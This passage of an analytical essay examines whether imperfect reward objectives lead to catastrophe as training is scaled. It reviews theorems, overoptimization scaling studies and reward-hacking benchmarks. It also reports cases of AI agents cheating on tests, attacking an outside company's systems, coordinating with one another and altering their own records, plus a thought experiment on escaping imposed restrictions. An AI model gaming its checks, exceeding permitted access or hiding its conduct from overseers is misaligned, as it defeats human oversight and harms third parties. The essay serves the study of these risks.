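$$0.5\log_2 50+0.5\log_2 0.505\approx 2.82-0.49=2.33\text{ bits}.$$

In the simplest version of the model, where outcomes are either safe or unsafe, this is how many bits it takes to raise from 1 percent to 50 percent the chance that the agent's favourite outcome is safe. Guaranteeing a safe choice would take $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits.

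The factor $1/p$ appears because the designer has to specify the objective before anyone knows which outcomes will be attainable. Suppose each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. We can then imagine all the outcomes sorted at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The agent will pick the outcome with the highest proxy reward in that group. Because the designer can't tell which group it will be, they must provide about 2.33 bits of guidance for every group, or about 2.3 million bits in total. If the chance is one in a billion, the total is about 2.3 billion bits.

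A rater's choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so these figures are also the minimum numbers of comparisons needed. A thousand raters who each judge one pair a minute for eight hours a day could make 2.3 million comparisons in five days, but 2.3 billion would take them 13 years. Written text and detailed rubrics can carry much more than one bit per item, and 2.3 billion bits is only about 290 megabytes, so the larger number isn't obviously out of reach for a developer.

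The formula also gives an upper limit on the expected value a designer can achieve with too little information. Suppose the threshold requires 2.3 billion bits. With half that many, the expected value is at most 0.31, and with a thousandth, it is at most 0.016, barely better than with an arbitrary objective. Because the limit falls gradually as information decreases, an objective that narrowly misses the requirement need not lead to catastrophe. Actual performance may be well below the limit if the bits concern the wrong outcomes. Unlike the results of El-Mhamdi and Hoang, these findings do not depend on heavy-tailed errors.

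Marklund and colleagues give much larger figures. For the coding agent, an outcome is the complete record of future prompts, incoming data and logs. They estimate that specifying one record might take terabytes, and that the designer would need a contingency plan listing perhaps millions or billions of them. The numbers above are smaller because they measure the information needed to pick out a safe record, not its length. If one record in a thousand is safe, the designer and the agent can agree on a numbered list of random records, and the designer can send the number of the first safe one. This takes about ten bits, however long the records are.

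The table shows how the requirement grows as the baseline falls, with the threshold still at 0.5.

| Baseline | Bits in brackets | Total if $p$ is one in a million | Total if $p$ is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.3 | 2.3 million bits | 2.3 billion bits |
| one in a million | 9.0 | 9.0 million bits | 9.0 billion bits |
| $10^{-100}$ | 165 | 165 million bits | 165 billion bits |
| $2^{-8\text{ trillion}}$ | 4 trillion | half a million terabytes | half a billion terabytes |

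The scale that Marklund and colleagues describe requires something like the last row's assumption, that safe outcomes are so rare that it takes a terabyte to single one out. That would be true if outcomes included every possible string of bytes, since nearly all of those are gibberish. But no agent could make the company's systems produce most of them, and a designer needn't provide information to exclude what can't happen. The share of safe records is surely much larger among those that could occur, though nobody knows how large.

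### Some optimisation beats none

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts from the best uninformed policies and shifts towards those that score higher on the proxy, while a penalty on KL divergence keeps it close to where it started. A parameter $\lambda$ sets the optimisation pressure. When $\lambda$ is zero, the agent chooses among those policies at random, and as $\lambda$ rises, the proxy has more influence on its choice.

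The theorem shows that for any limit on information, however low, there is a proxy within that limit and a level of pressure above zero at which the agent beats the contemporary value. The only condition is that some of the uninformed policies might really be better than others, since otherwise choosing among them would gain nothing.

In the proof, the proxy is a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus independent random noise. The expected true value rises as $\lambda$ increases from zero, with an initial slope equal to the copy's scale factor times the average variance of the policies' true values. If half the policies are worth 0.4 and half are worth 0.6, the variance is 0.01. With a scale factor of one tenth, the slope is 0.001 per unit of $\lambda$, so the guaranteed gain could be negligible.

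Developers can limit optimisation pressure, for example by stopping training early, but the theorem doesn't show how much pressure is right. Its proof covers only the slope at zero, so it doesn't show where the rise ends. In the table of safe results above, the slightly informed objective does better than random behaviour when the agent considers ten policies, but worse when it considers a hundred. Developers could predict this reversal only if they knew the percentages in advance.

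It also guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists. A real developer's proxy may have errors that depend on the true goal, in which case even slight optimization pressure can do harm, as in the earlier example where an agent shifts its effort from real work to gaming the measure.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The information bound assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns how bad one blackout is learns nothing about an identical blackout an hour later. Real preferences about similar outcomes are related, and machine learning works because systems generalise from some cases to others.

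Marklund and colleagues address this in a second theorem. They divide the outcomes into cells and assume that the reward is the same throughout a cell but independent between cells, so the agent generalises perfectly within each cell and not at all beyond it. The bound keeps its form, except that $p$ is now the attainability of the most attainable cell. They argue that generalisation is unlikely to help much, because if similar outcomes are equally attainable, a cell is no more attainable than any single outcome in it, and the factor remains in the millions or billions.

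This holds only if the outcomes in a cell are attainable in the same environments, and it is not enough for them to have equal chances of being attainable. Suppose each outcome independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. A cell of 1,000 outcomes then has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing at least one attainable outcome, and the requirement drops from 2.3 million bits to 2,300. For cells of a million outcomes, the chance is 63 percent and the requirement is below 4 bits.

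The coding agent's records probably lie between these extremes. Two records may differ only in a few timestamps, and which of them can occur may depend on accidents nobody cares about. If so, a cell such as "the grid ran all year with its safety devices intact" could be attainable in almost any environment, even though each exact record in it is very improbable. But that description is so broad that it also fits a year in which the agent quietly took over the company's accounts. To make every record in a cell equally good, the designer would have to describe narrower cells, which are harder to attain. The size of the requirement therefore depends on how far human preferences reduce to broad conditions that are usually achievable, a question neither theorem addresses.

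Both theorems also assume that an outcome's value is unrelated to whether it is attainable. But people spend much of their effort making good outcomes easier to reach than bad ones, for example by building circuit breakers into power grids and having auditors check companies. Such safeguards should improve outcomes even when an agent has a poor objective, unless the agent is capable enough to get around them.

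A more powerful agent can attain more outcomes, so $p$ rises and the bound falls, which fits badly with the idea that danger grows with capability. If an agent could achieve anything, the designer would have to specify only one safe outcome, since there would be no need for contingencies. The bound assumes a perfect optimiser and doesn't describe what happens as an agent becomes stronger. In the example with 1,000 outcomes, risk does grow with capability, but capability there means searching a fixed set of outcomes more thoroughly. Real systems become able to attain more outcomes and to search more thoroughly at the same time.

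A third assumption is that the designer sets the objective once, before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues call this clearly not optimal. They suggest the designer could give feedback while watching the agent act, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of or infer people's preferences from the world around it. In the version with a million groups, a designer who can wait until the attainable group is known needs only 2.33 bits, because the other groups no longer matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar benefit from updating an incomplete proxy. The benefit disappears if the agent does something irreversible before the correction arrives, or if the designer can't judge the outcomes that a very capable agent is choosing between. Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when continual updating would prevent catastrophe to future work.

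Finally, Marklund and colleagues assume that the agent knows its environment and fully maximises the proxy. They write that their results apply to any objective that today's industrial methods produce, but acknowledge that developers usually stop training early and then deploy the model with its parameters frozen. Such a model isn't explicitly maximising anything when people use it, though it may behave as if it were. Marklund and colleagues regard the conditions under which frozen systems are safe as an open question.

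Barnett and Gillen think two conditions are enough for catastrophe, even if the AI is not a perfect maximiser: it can carry out projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project, with years of work and many chances to take an irreversible step, and training on its behaviour has left it with goals nobody intended. Such an AI is closer than a perfect maximiser to the systems developers hope to build. But the argument is informal, and Barnett and Gillen think it plausible that some of its sections contain mistakes that would dramatically change their conclusions.

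### Extinction and the limits of simple models

The theorems assume that skilled pursuit of an arbitrary objective is worse than random behaviour, and Marklund and colleagues support this assumption mainly with the story of the robot. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) set out a fuller argument for a more extreme claim, which they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, though they take no position on whether it is true. Its weak version is that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction, whether the goal is defined by outcomes or by rules about actions.

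The weak version is a statement about a limit. It could be true even if no AI system ever gets near the necessary level of optimisation, which is why Kovarik and colleagues think that people sceptical of AI risk can accept it. Nobody has a quantitative version, which would estimate how much optimisation causes undesirable outcomes and how this depends on the goal. Anyone who wanted to use the law to set a pace or a ceiling for AI would need the quantitative version, and it would have to include both the breaking point and the point of extinction, since the two could be far apart.

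The argument for the weak version begins with the claim that concepts like happiness or being alive are hard to define precisely enough to serve as a target. An agent with a slightly wrong target has reasons to disrupt its surroundings, because it can modify or dismantle almost anything for resources. Enough disruption would kill the people who depend on those surroundings. They would probably object long before that, which gives the agent a further reason to remove them early. The remaining defence is to restrict what the agent can do, but Kovarik and colleagues argue that this will fail by default against a sufficiently powerful agent.

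They illustrate that last step with a robot whose owners draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot to which the order doesn't apply, or damage its own cameras so that it no longer sees the line. It could also use an effect its owners don't know about, much as Wi-Fi signals turned out to reveal what is behind a wall. In the grid example, denying the coding agent access to the simulator would be the equivalent of the chalk circle. That would stop the trick that Marklund and colleagues describe, but whether it would stop a much more capable agent depends on how many other ways there are to get the same result.

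Kovarik and colleagues then ask what a formal model would need before anyone could use it to test this argument. They compare the problem to a dispute over whether a rocket will hit the Moon. If one side says that it will miss because the Moon moves, a model with a stationary Moon can't settle the matter, however accurate it is in other respects. By the same reasoning, a model of extinction risk must meet several conditions:

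- The things people care about can't be basic building blocks. A model in which the agent chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm" assumes away the difficulty of defining them.
- The agent must be able to modify or dismantle almost any part of the environment.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction. CoastRunners fails here, even if one interprets a crash as the death of the boat's captain.
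- The environment must offer at least one way round restrictions, such as other agents who respond flexibly, the ability to make copies, restrictions that are themselves physical objects, or processes that the designer doesn't know about.

The modellers must also have tried to represent reality with reasonable accuracy. If the aim is a proof, experts must also be able to find the near-optimal strategy for each goal of interest and prove that it is near-optimal. This requirement conflicts with the others, which all make a model more complicated. The real world meets all the other conditions but nobody can solve it, while simple decision problems and some variants of poker are solvable but lack most of what the argument is about. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that existing scientific methods might be unable to detect the risk, if it is real, because theory may be too hard and experiments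 might require building the systems whose danger is in question.

The model of Marklund and colleagues is simple enough to prove theorems about. Its outcomes have no parts that an agent could dismantle, and each outcome's value is a random number. The model can show what follows if most attainable outcomes are bad, but it can't test whether they are. This weakens the theorems as evidence for catastrophe, but it equally weakens the objection that a real danger would have produced a proof by now, since a model simple enough for proofs may be too simple to contain the danger.

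Kovarik and colleagues see hope in splitting the question into smaller ones that researchers can answer separately with manageable models. In the grid example, developers can give a coding agent a simulated grid and watch whether it loosens safety thresholds or edits its own tests, which doesn't require a model of human extinction.

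## What has been observed as models and training were scaled up

Researchers can't test by experiment whether imperfect objectives would lead to human extinction, but they can measure how well a model meets the true goal as they optimize it harder for a proxy. Scaling can mean enlarging the model that acts, enlarging the reward model that scores it, collecting more human judgements or running reinforcement learning for longer. If the resulting model is more capable, people give it longer and harder tasks. These changes don't all move the gap between proxy and goal in the same direction, so it helps to look at them separately.

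### The first measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements for language models. They needed to be able to check results against the true goal at any time, and human ratings were too expensive for that, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a "gold" judge and treated its scores as the truth. They used the gold model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters to predict those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by best-of-n selection or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

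They measured how far the optimised model had moved from the starting model by $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the KL divergence between them. The gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

A larger $\alpha$ means a larger benefit from optimisation, and a larger $\beta$ means that the proxy's errors cancel that benefit sooner. With best-of-n selection, the true reward peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance, whatever the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

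For example, if $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, best-of-n selection reaches its peak at about 1,400 answers, but a developer would have to draw about 200 billion to lose the whole gain. These numbers are so far apart because the distance grows very slowly with $n$. Reinforcement learning doesn't limit the distance in this way, since each update starts from the model that the last one produced.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. In this setting, at least, a developer could have forecast the decline from smaller experiments.

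The gold score peaked higher with larger reward models. With reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly depended on the reward model's size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. An acting model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes and warned that they could have missed a trend.

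They also tried the usual penalty on distance from the base model. Like stopping early, the penalty ended the run at a shorter distance but didn't improve the true reward at any given distance. They thought this result might depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues mostly blamed the decline on answers unlike those the proxy had learned from, since independent, normally distributed noise can't reverse the gains. If longer answers are better in the training data, for instance, a reward model may go on rewarding length past the point where it helps. The experiment didn't measure what people want directly, because the gold model is itself only a proxy for that. It also didn't cover deliberate manipulation of a reward model, because the language models weren't capable enough. Gao and colleagues expected that their curves might break down for models that were.

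### Better reward models and more comparisons

The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the true goal. The formula Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too. Models with less capacity also relied more on simple features such as length, which slightly favours larger models.

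Gao and colleagues had found that more preference data helped, but they couldn't state a clean law for how much. Below about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models did little better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied a law. In their model, each possible answer has a normally distributed true reward, and the developer learns about the answers from $M$ comparisons. The possible gain is then roughly proportional to

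$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The reason is simple. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $2M$ draws from a normal distribution is only about $\sqrt{2\ln 2M}$ standard deviations above the average. That is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000.

The researchers tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons, then scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The peak true reward grew about as slowly as the formula predicts. For the smallest proxy, the data can't distinguish growth with $\sqrt{\log M}$ from growth with $\log M$, but clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$.

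The practical advice is to let the drift $K$ grow with $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of drift. A developer who scales up both reinforcement learning and preference data tenfold may therefore still be increasing the optimization pressure too fast.

Their proof also addresses when further optimization starts to lower the true reward. It uses the best estimate of the true reward that the data allow, which makes the expected proxy reward equal the expected true reward. Under these assumptions, scarce data alone would make the true reward level off as optimization increases, but not fall. It can fall only if the reward model is a worse estimate than the data allow.

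Real reward models do make such errors, and greater size doesn't reliably remove them. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs consisting of a good answer and one written to exploit the scorer. On average, they scored the good answer higher 68 to 84 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than some with 3 or 8 billion on most kinds of attack. In the hedge-stripping category, a 3-billion-parameter model scored the good answer higher only 21 percent of the time, so optimising for its score there would reliably make answers worse. These results are compatible with those of Gao and colleagues, who held the data fixed and varied only the size, whereas these eight models come from several families that also differ in other ways.

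### More capable agents with a wrong reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) kept the proxy fixed and made the agent more capable. They built nine faulty rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, COVID response, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. Some rewards gave the wrong weight to something that mattered, some used a related but different quantity, and one measured the right thing in too small an area. The researchers then varied the number of parameters in the agent's network by two to four orders of magnitude.

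The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, suddenly in four of them. In one, an agent controlled some of the cars merging onto a highway. The designer wanted short journeys, but the reward was average speed. Small networks slowed the highway traffic slightly to let their cars in. Larger ones stopped the merging cars on the ramp, which raised average speed because the more numerous cars on the highway no longer had to brake. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change a phase transition, and they point out that extrapolating from smaller agents would not have revealed it.

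In the COVID simulation, the reward left out the political damage caused by restrictions. A larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average severity of the rules low. But it restricted people before there were visible signs of infection, which the true reward penalized. The political damage resembles the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, although this agent did well on everything the reward included.

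Four of the nine rewards did no such damage as the networks grew. In one version of Riverraid, the reward encouraged the plane to survive while shooting as little as possible, and the true goal was the game's score. Better pilots flew further and collected more points on the way, so both rose together. (Some agents did find a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level.)

Pan and colleagues varied capability in other ways. In Riverraid, when the proxy put too little weight on smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic simulation, finer control over the cars lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have missed the decline.

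These agents were tiny by current standards, and the researchers had deliberately put the faults in the rewards. The study shows that greater capability alone can make a tolerable proxy harmful, and that the change can be abrupt. Its results can't be used to estimate how often this happens when developers have tried to get the reward right.

### Larger language models and longer tasks

A traffic agent's only information about what its designer wants is the reward. A language model also receives instructions, and has learned from pretraining some of what people usually mean by them, so a larger model could be better at inferring the intention behind a faulty target.

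*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares models of different sizes that answer questions about images. In its experiments, larger models did better with the better of two reward designs, but size didn't fix the worse one. With the better design and clean data, the rate of reward hacking fell from 25.5 percent for a model with 2 billion parameters to 11.9 percent for one with 32 billion. Ambiguous data raised the rate at every size, to 15.8 percent for the largest model. With the worse design, the reward signal still pointed the wrong way at 32 billion parameters.

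*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each agent got a written specification and visible tests that check one feature at a time. A hidden set of tests combines those features the way a real user would. The researchers call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap.

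Every frontier agent could pass nearly all the visible tests. The gap between the shares of visible and hidden tests passed was smaller for models that scored higher on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but even the strongest models had some gap. The gap grew sharply with the size of the reference program. Its 90th percentile, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation, since some long programs divide neatly into independent parts.

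When Zhao and colleagues let the agents revise their programs repeatedly, the gap persisted, and in several settings the worst cases got worse with more steps. An agent can use each revision to repair its design, but it may also find something that merely passes.

Not all of this gap is reward hacking in the usual sense. One agent clearly cheated by producing a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorised answers to the tests. But an agent that writes working features that fail to share data may simply be a poor programmer. Stronger models could therefore have smaller gaps because they are better at engineering, even if they are just as willing to cheat.

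*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by putting detectable exploits into text games. The rate of hacking rose steadily with game difficulty across most of the games and most of the five recent models tested. Instructions to obey the rules reduced hacking but did not end it, and a model that kept its memory between games tended to keep cheating once it had started.

Greater difficulty can also reduce cheating. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), small models that had learned to hack during reinforcement learning also cheated on ordinary programming problems. On the harder of two problem sets, cheating accounted for 10 to 14 percent of the solutions that passed the visible tests, less than on the easier set, perhaps because cheating was harder too. Difficult problems make both cheating and honest solutions harder for a weak model, but a stronger model may still find a way to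 cheat when it can't solve the problem honestly.

### More reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also change what a model aims at. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an unfinished OpenAI model that was asked for a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned about this and answered 4.

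To measure the tendency, the researchers took two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a particular coding style while OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style, and the other learned the reverse. If the first copy uses the style 90 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, the "grader gap" is 70 points, and the model is following the grader. Both sets of documents mention the style equally often, so familiarity with the style can't explain the gap.

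Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a single run of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The grader gap grew during training, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and leadership, stayed near zero. They also tested honesty. In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, but can finish its task only by breaking that promise. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, while the early version's behaviour depended on this much less.

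The method passes a basic check. The open model gpt-oss-120b had a grader gap of 33 points, while a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards had a gap of 86. But the o3 result comes from one training run, and the released model went through further training that may have changed the behaviour. Højmark and colleagues also cite two findings from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of the grader in about 5 percent of sampled episodes. According to the Fable 5 card, that model increasingly keeps track of whether its environment can be exploited.

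In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues. They taught models about some programming hacks, through invented documents or the prompt, and then trained them on coding tasks where those hacks worked. Models that learned to use the hacks also misbehaved in unrelated tests.

Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. When the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all the models still learned to use them under most settings. The wider misbehaviour was less consistent. One 7-billion-parameter model misbehaved in 65 percent of trials on a test called Frame Colleague but in only 4 percent on another about disrupting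 a monitor. Model size had no clear effect. Within one family, the larger model misbehaved more often overall (6 percent against 4) when the hacks were in the prompt, but less often (6 percent against 10 to 13) when the models had learned of them from documents.

Golechha and colleagues also found that a stronger penalty for drift made one model misbehave less on the unrelated tests. The model still hacked, but its written reasoning now described an honest attempt at the problem, so a developer who checked that reasoning for signs of cheating would have been falsely reassured.

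In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew to be hackable. They think ordinary training could plausibly have produced a similar model if Anthropic had not worked to prevent reward hacking.

The resulting model, called Hacker-Opus, cheated in training and behaved worse in other settings. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it left its permitted area and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. The version before this training never attempted an unauthorised attack in the same tests. Hacker-Opus was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on biological weapons when a grader seemed likely to reward it.

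Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved when no grader was apparent and misbehaviour could earn no reward. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue reward beyond the current task. The third step of the argument for restraint predicts that a system with a wrong goal will resist correction, yet Hacker-Opus, which had a wrong goal and considerable skill, did not appear to pursue anything beyond the task. However, ordinary behavioural tests barely revealed that anything was wrong with it.

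The experiment deliberately removed the developers' defences, so it shows what those defences are meant to prevent but gives little evidence of how often they fail. Qi and colleagues recommend checking training environments for weaknesses and monitoring training runs. They also recommend inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the task is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to defy its developers when a hack is rewarded. They expect hacking to become harder to eliminate as models get smarter.

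### Cheating on capability tests

Reward hacking also interferes with measuring how capable a model is. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses over 100 coding tasks, which range from a few minutes to a day long.

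METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. For example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer to one task. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. METR's estimate for Sol depends almost entirely on how one treats the cheating attempts.

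| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tests |

The figures differ so much because the estimate depends on the point at which success drops below one half. If a model cheats on the longest tasks and those attempts count as successes, its success rate never drops that far within the range of the tests. Leaving those attempts out removes all the data for several of those tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Its usual method gives 11.3 hours, which Transformer describes as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

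A high rate of detected cheating is hard to interpret because it depends on how the prompt describes the task and how well the testers detect cheating. METR found the result somewhat reassuring, because a developer can catch a model that misbehaves openly. It would worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence.

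An argument that treats more cheating as a bad sign and less cheating as what might be a worse one is uncomfortable, but the question can still be answered. METR says that telling the two apart would take deep access to a developer's internal systems, which testers who see a model shortly before its release don't have. METR was also not fully independent, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report, although METR says this changed none of its conclusions.

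Other indicators have improved. OpenAI scores its models on a set of beneficial traits and reports substantial gains from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5 Thinking that August and GPT-5.5 Thinking in April 2026. Sol came only about two months later. A model can improve on the conduct its developer scores and still cheat on a long programming task, and Hacker-Opus shows how much a model's conduct in the two settings can differ.

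### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, which requires an agent to exploit a particular software weakness and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, as proof. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI first said the agents broke in to steal the solutions.

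For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and coordinated to fool the automatic scorer. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

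By then they hardly needed the solutions, because within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify them if they had obtained a flag improperly. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented the transcript check.

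One reading is that the objectives failed. The agents were pursuing a passing score, while OpenAI wanted to know whether they could exploit the software. Many identified Hugging Face as outside their task and attacked it anyway. Qi and colleagues' work supports this reading, because Hacker-Opus behaved similarly in a simulation of the incident, while its predecessor never attacked in such tests. Both had the same opportunity, so opportunity alone can't explain the difference. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for the real incidents. They know about Anthropic's training, but OpenAI's may have been different.

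The other reading is that security and test design failed. OpenAI had told the agents to break into software and had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. The agents with impossible tasks were usually the ones that began looking for ways to cheat, much as hacking rises with difficulty in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. The agents could communicate because they shared a service that doesn't keep its users apart. With proper isolation, many agents would simply have failed at their impossible tasks. Even an accurate description of the scoring might have removed the motive to cheat, since the agents already had enough flags to pass.

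Anthropic's experience fits both readings. Anthropic has assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. A scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests found three of them. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, because it had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants developers to investigate the motives behind such behaviour and how training and deployment produced them.

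The two readings are compatible, since flawed objectives would explain why the agents tried and weak security would explain why they succeeded. But the readings lead to different priorities. If security was the main problem, developers can fix it without changing the pace of training. If the objectives were at fault, better isolation gives developers more time, but more capable agents will need ever stronger isolation. The evidence seems to me insufficient to tell which contributed more.

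The number of agents was a kind of optimisation pressure. If each agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way to contact the others, a single run would almost certainly look safe, but among 20,000 agents there is an 86 percent chance that at least one succeeds, and it can then tell the rest. Some agents ran experiments that endangered their own scores to gather information for the group, which an agent interested only in its own reward would have little reason to do. METR's account has gaps because its investigators had so much material that they had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, and because some of the communication was missing from their data.

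### Direction, and the missing breaking point

On a fixed task, larger language models mostly come closer to doing what the developer wanted. Pan's agents often strayed further from this as they got larger, probably because the reward was their only source of information about the goal. Size seems to help when the model also has another source of information about the goal, such as a written specification. Longer reinforcement learning and longer tasks tend to move models further from what the developer wanted, although the evidence on reinforcement learning comes from few training runs.

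Developers change all of these together. Suppose that a better model narrows the gap by 10 percentage points on each task, but its users respond by giving it programs ten times as long. At the rate that Zhao and colleagues measured for the worst cases, the gap would widen by a net 17 points. How common hacking becomes in practice therefore depends partly on what people ask models to do, and it could rise even while the rate on a fixed test falls.

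The change in the kind of hacking is clearer. The boat in CoastRunners could damage only its score, while the agents in July damaged another company's systems. The published rates count hacks without measuring how much harm each one does. If the rate of hacking halved but the average harm per hack rose a hundredfold, total harm would rise fiftyfold.

None of this shows where a breaking point is or that frontier models have passed one. The stronger models in *SpecBench* did better on the hidden tests and had smaller gaps. Even with its cheating counted as failure, Sol did about as well as a leading model from earlier in the year. A model that cheats more can still do more useful work for its users.

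In the experiments that show the true reward rising and then falling, researchers could calculate the true reward. Even there, results differed on how much warning a developer would get. Gao and colleagues could predict their curve from smaller experiments, whereas the traffic agents changed their behaviour at a threshold, with no sign of the change in smaller agents.

Results from successive frontier models can't fill the gap, because each proxy has its own breaking point and developers change the proxy with each generation. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, for example, can't be plotted on one curve. To draw such a curve, a developer would have to keep the tasks and rewards fixed, save the model at many stages of a very long training run, and have independent experts judge the work at each stage. The o3 versions that Højmark and colleagues examined come closest, but they measured the model's deference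 to its grader, not the value of its work.

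## Whether an unknown breaking point is a reason to slow down

Nobody has plotted the curve that would show whether a frontier model has a breaking point and, if so, where it is. Maier and colleagues see this uncertainty as a reason to limit optimisation, but others could see it as a reason to continue until problems appear. To choose between these positions, we need to know how much of the argument for a limit is established and what rule to follow when deciding without the missing facts.

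### How much of the argument is proved

Maier and colleagues begin by rejecting what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that training produces a model that satisfies its developers' objective. For that to be true, optimisation error, estimation error and approximation error would all have to be zero, since none can be negative and so they can't cancel out. In practice, all three are above zero. It is all but proved, then, that models fall short of their objectives, but this implies little about danger. A chess program that plays slightly worse than perfect chess also fails to satisfy its objective. Their proposed remedies would even increase two of the errors, since stopping training early adds optimisation error and restricting a model's capacity adds approximation error. So by their own account, falling short of the stated objective can sometimes make a model safer.

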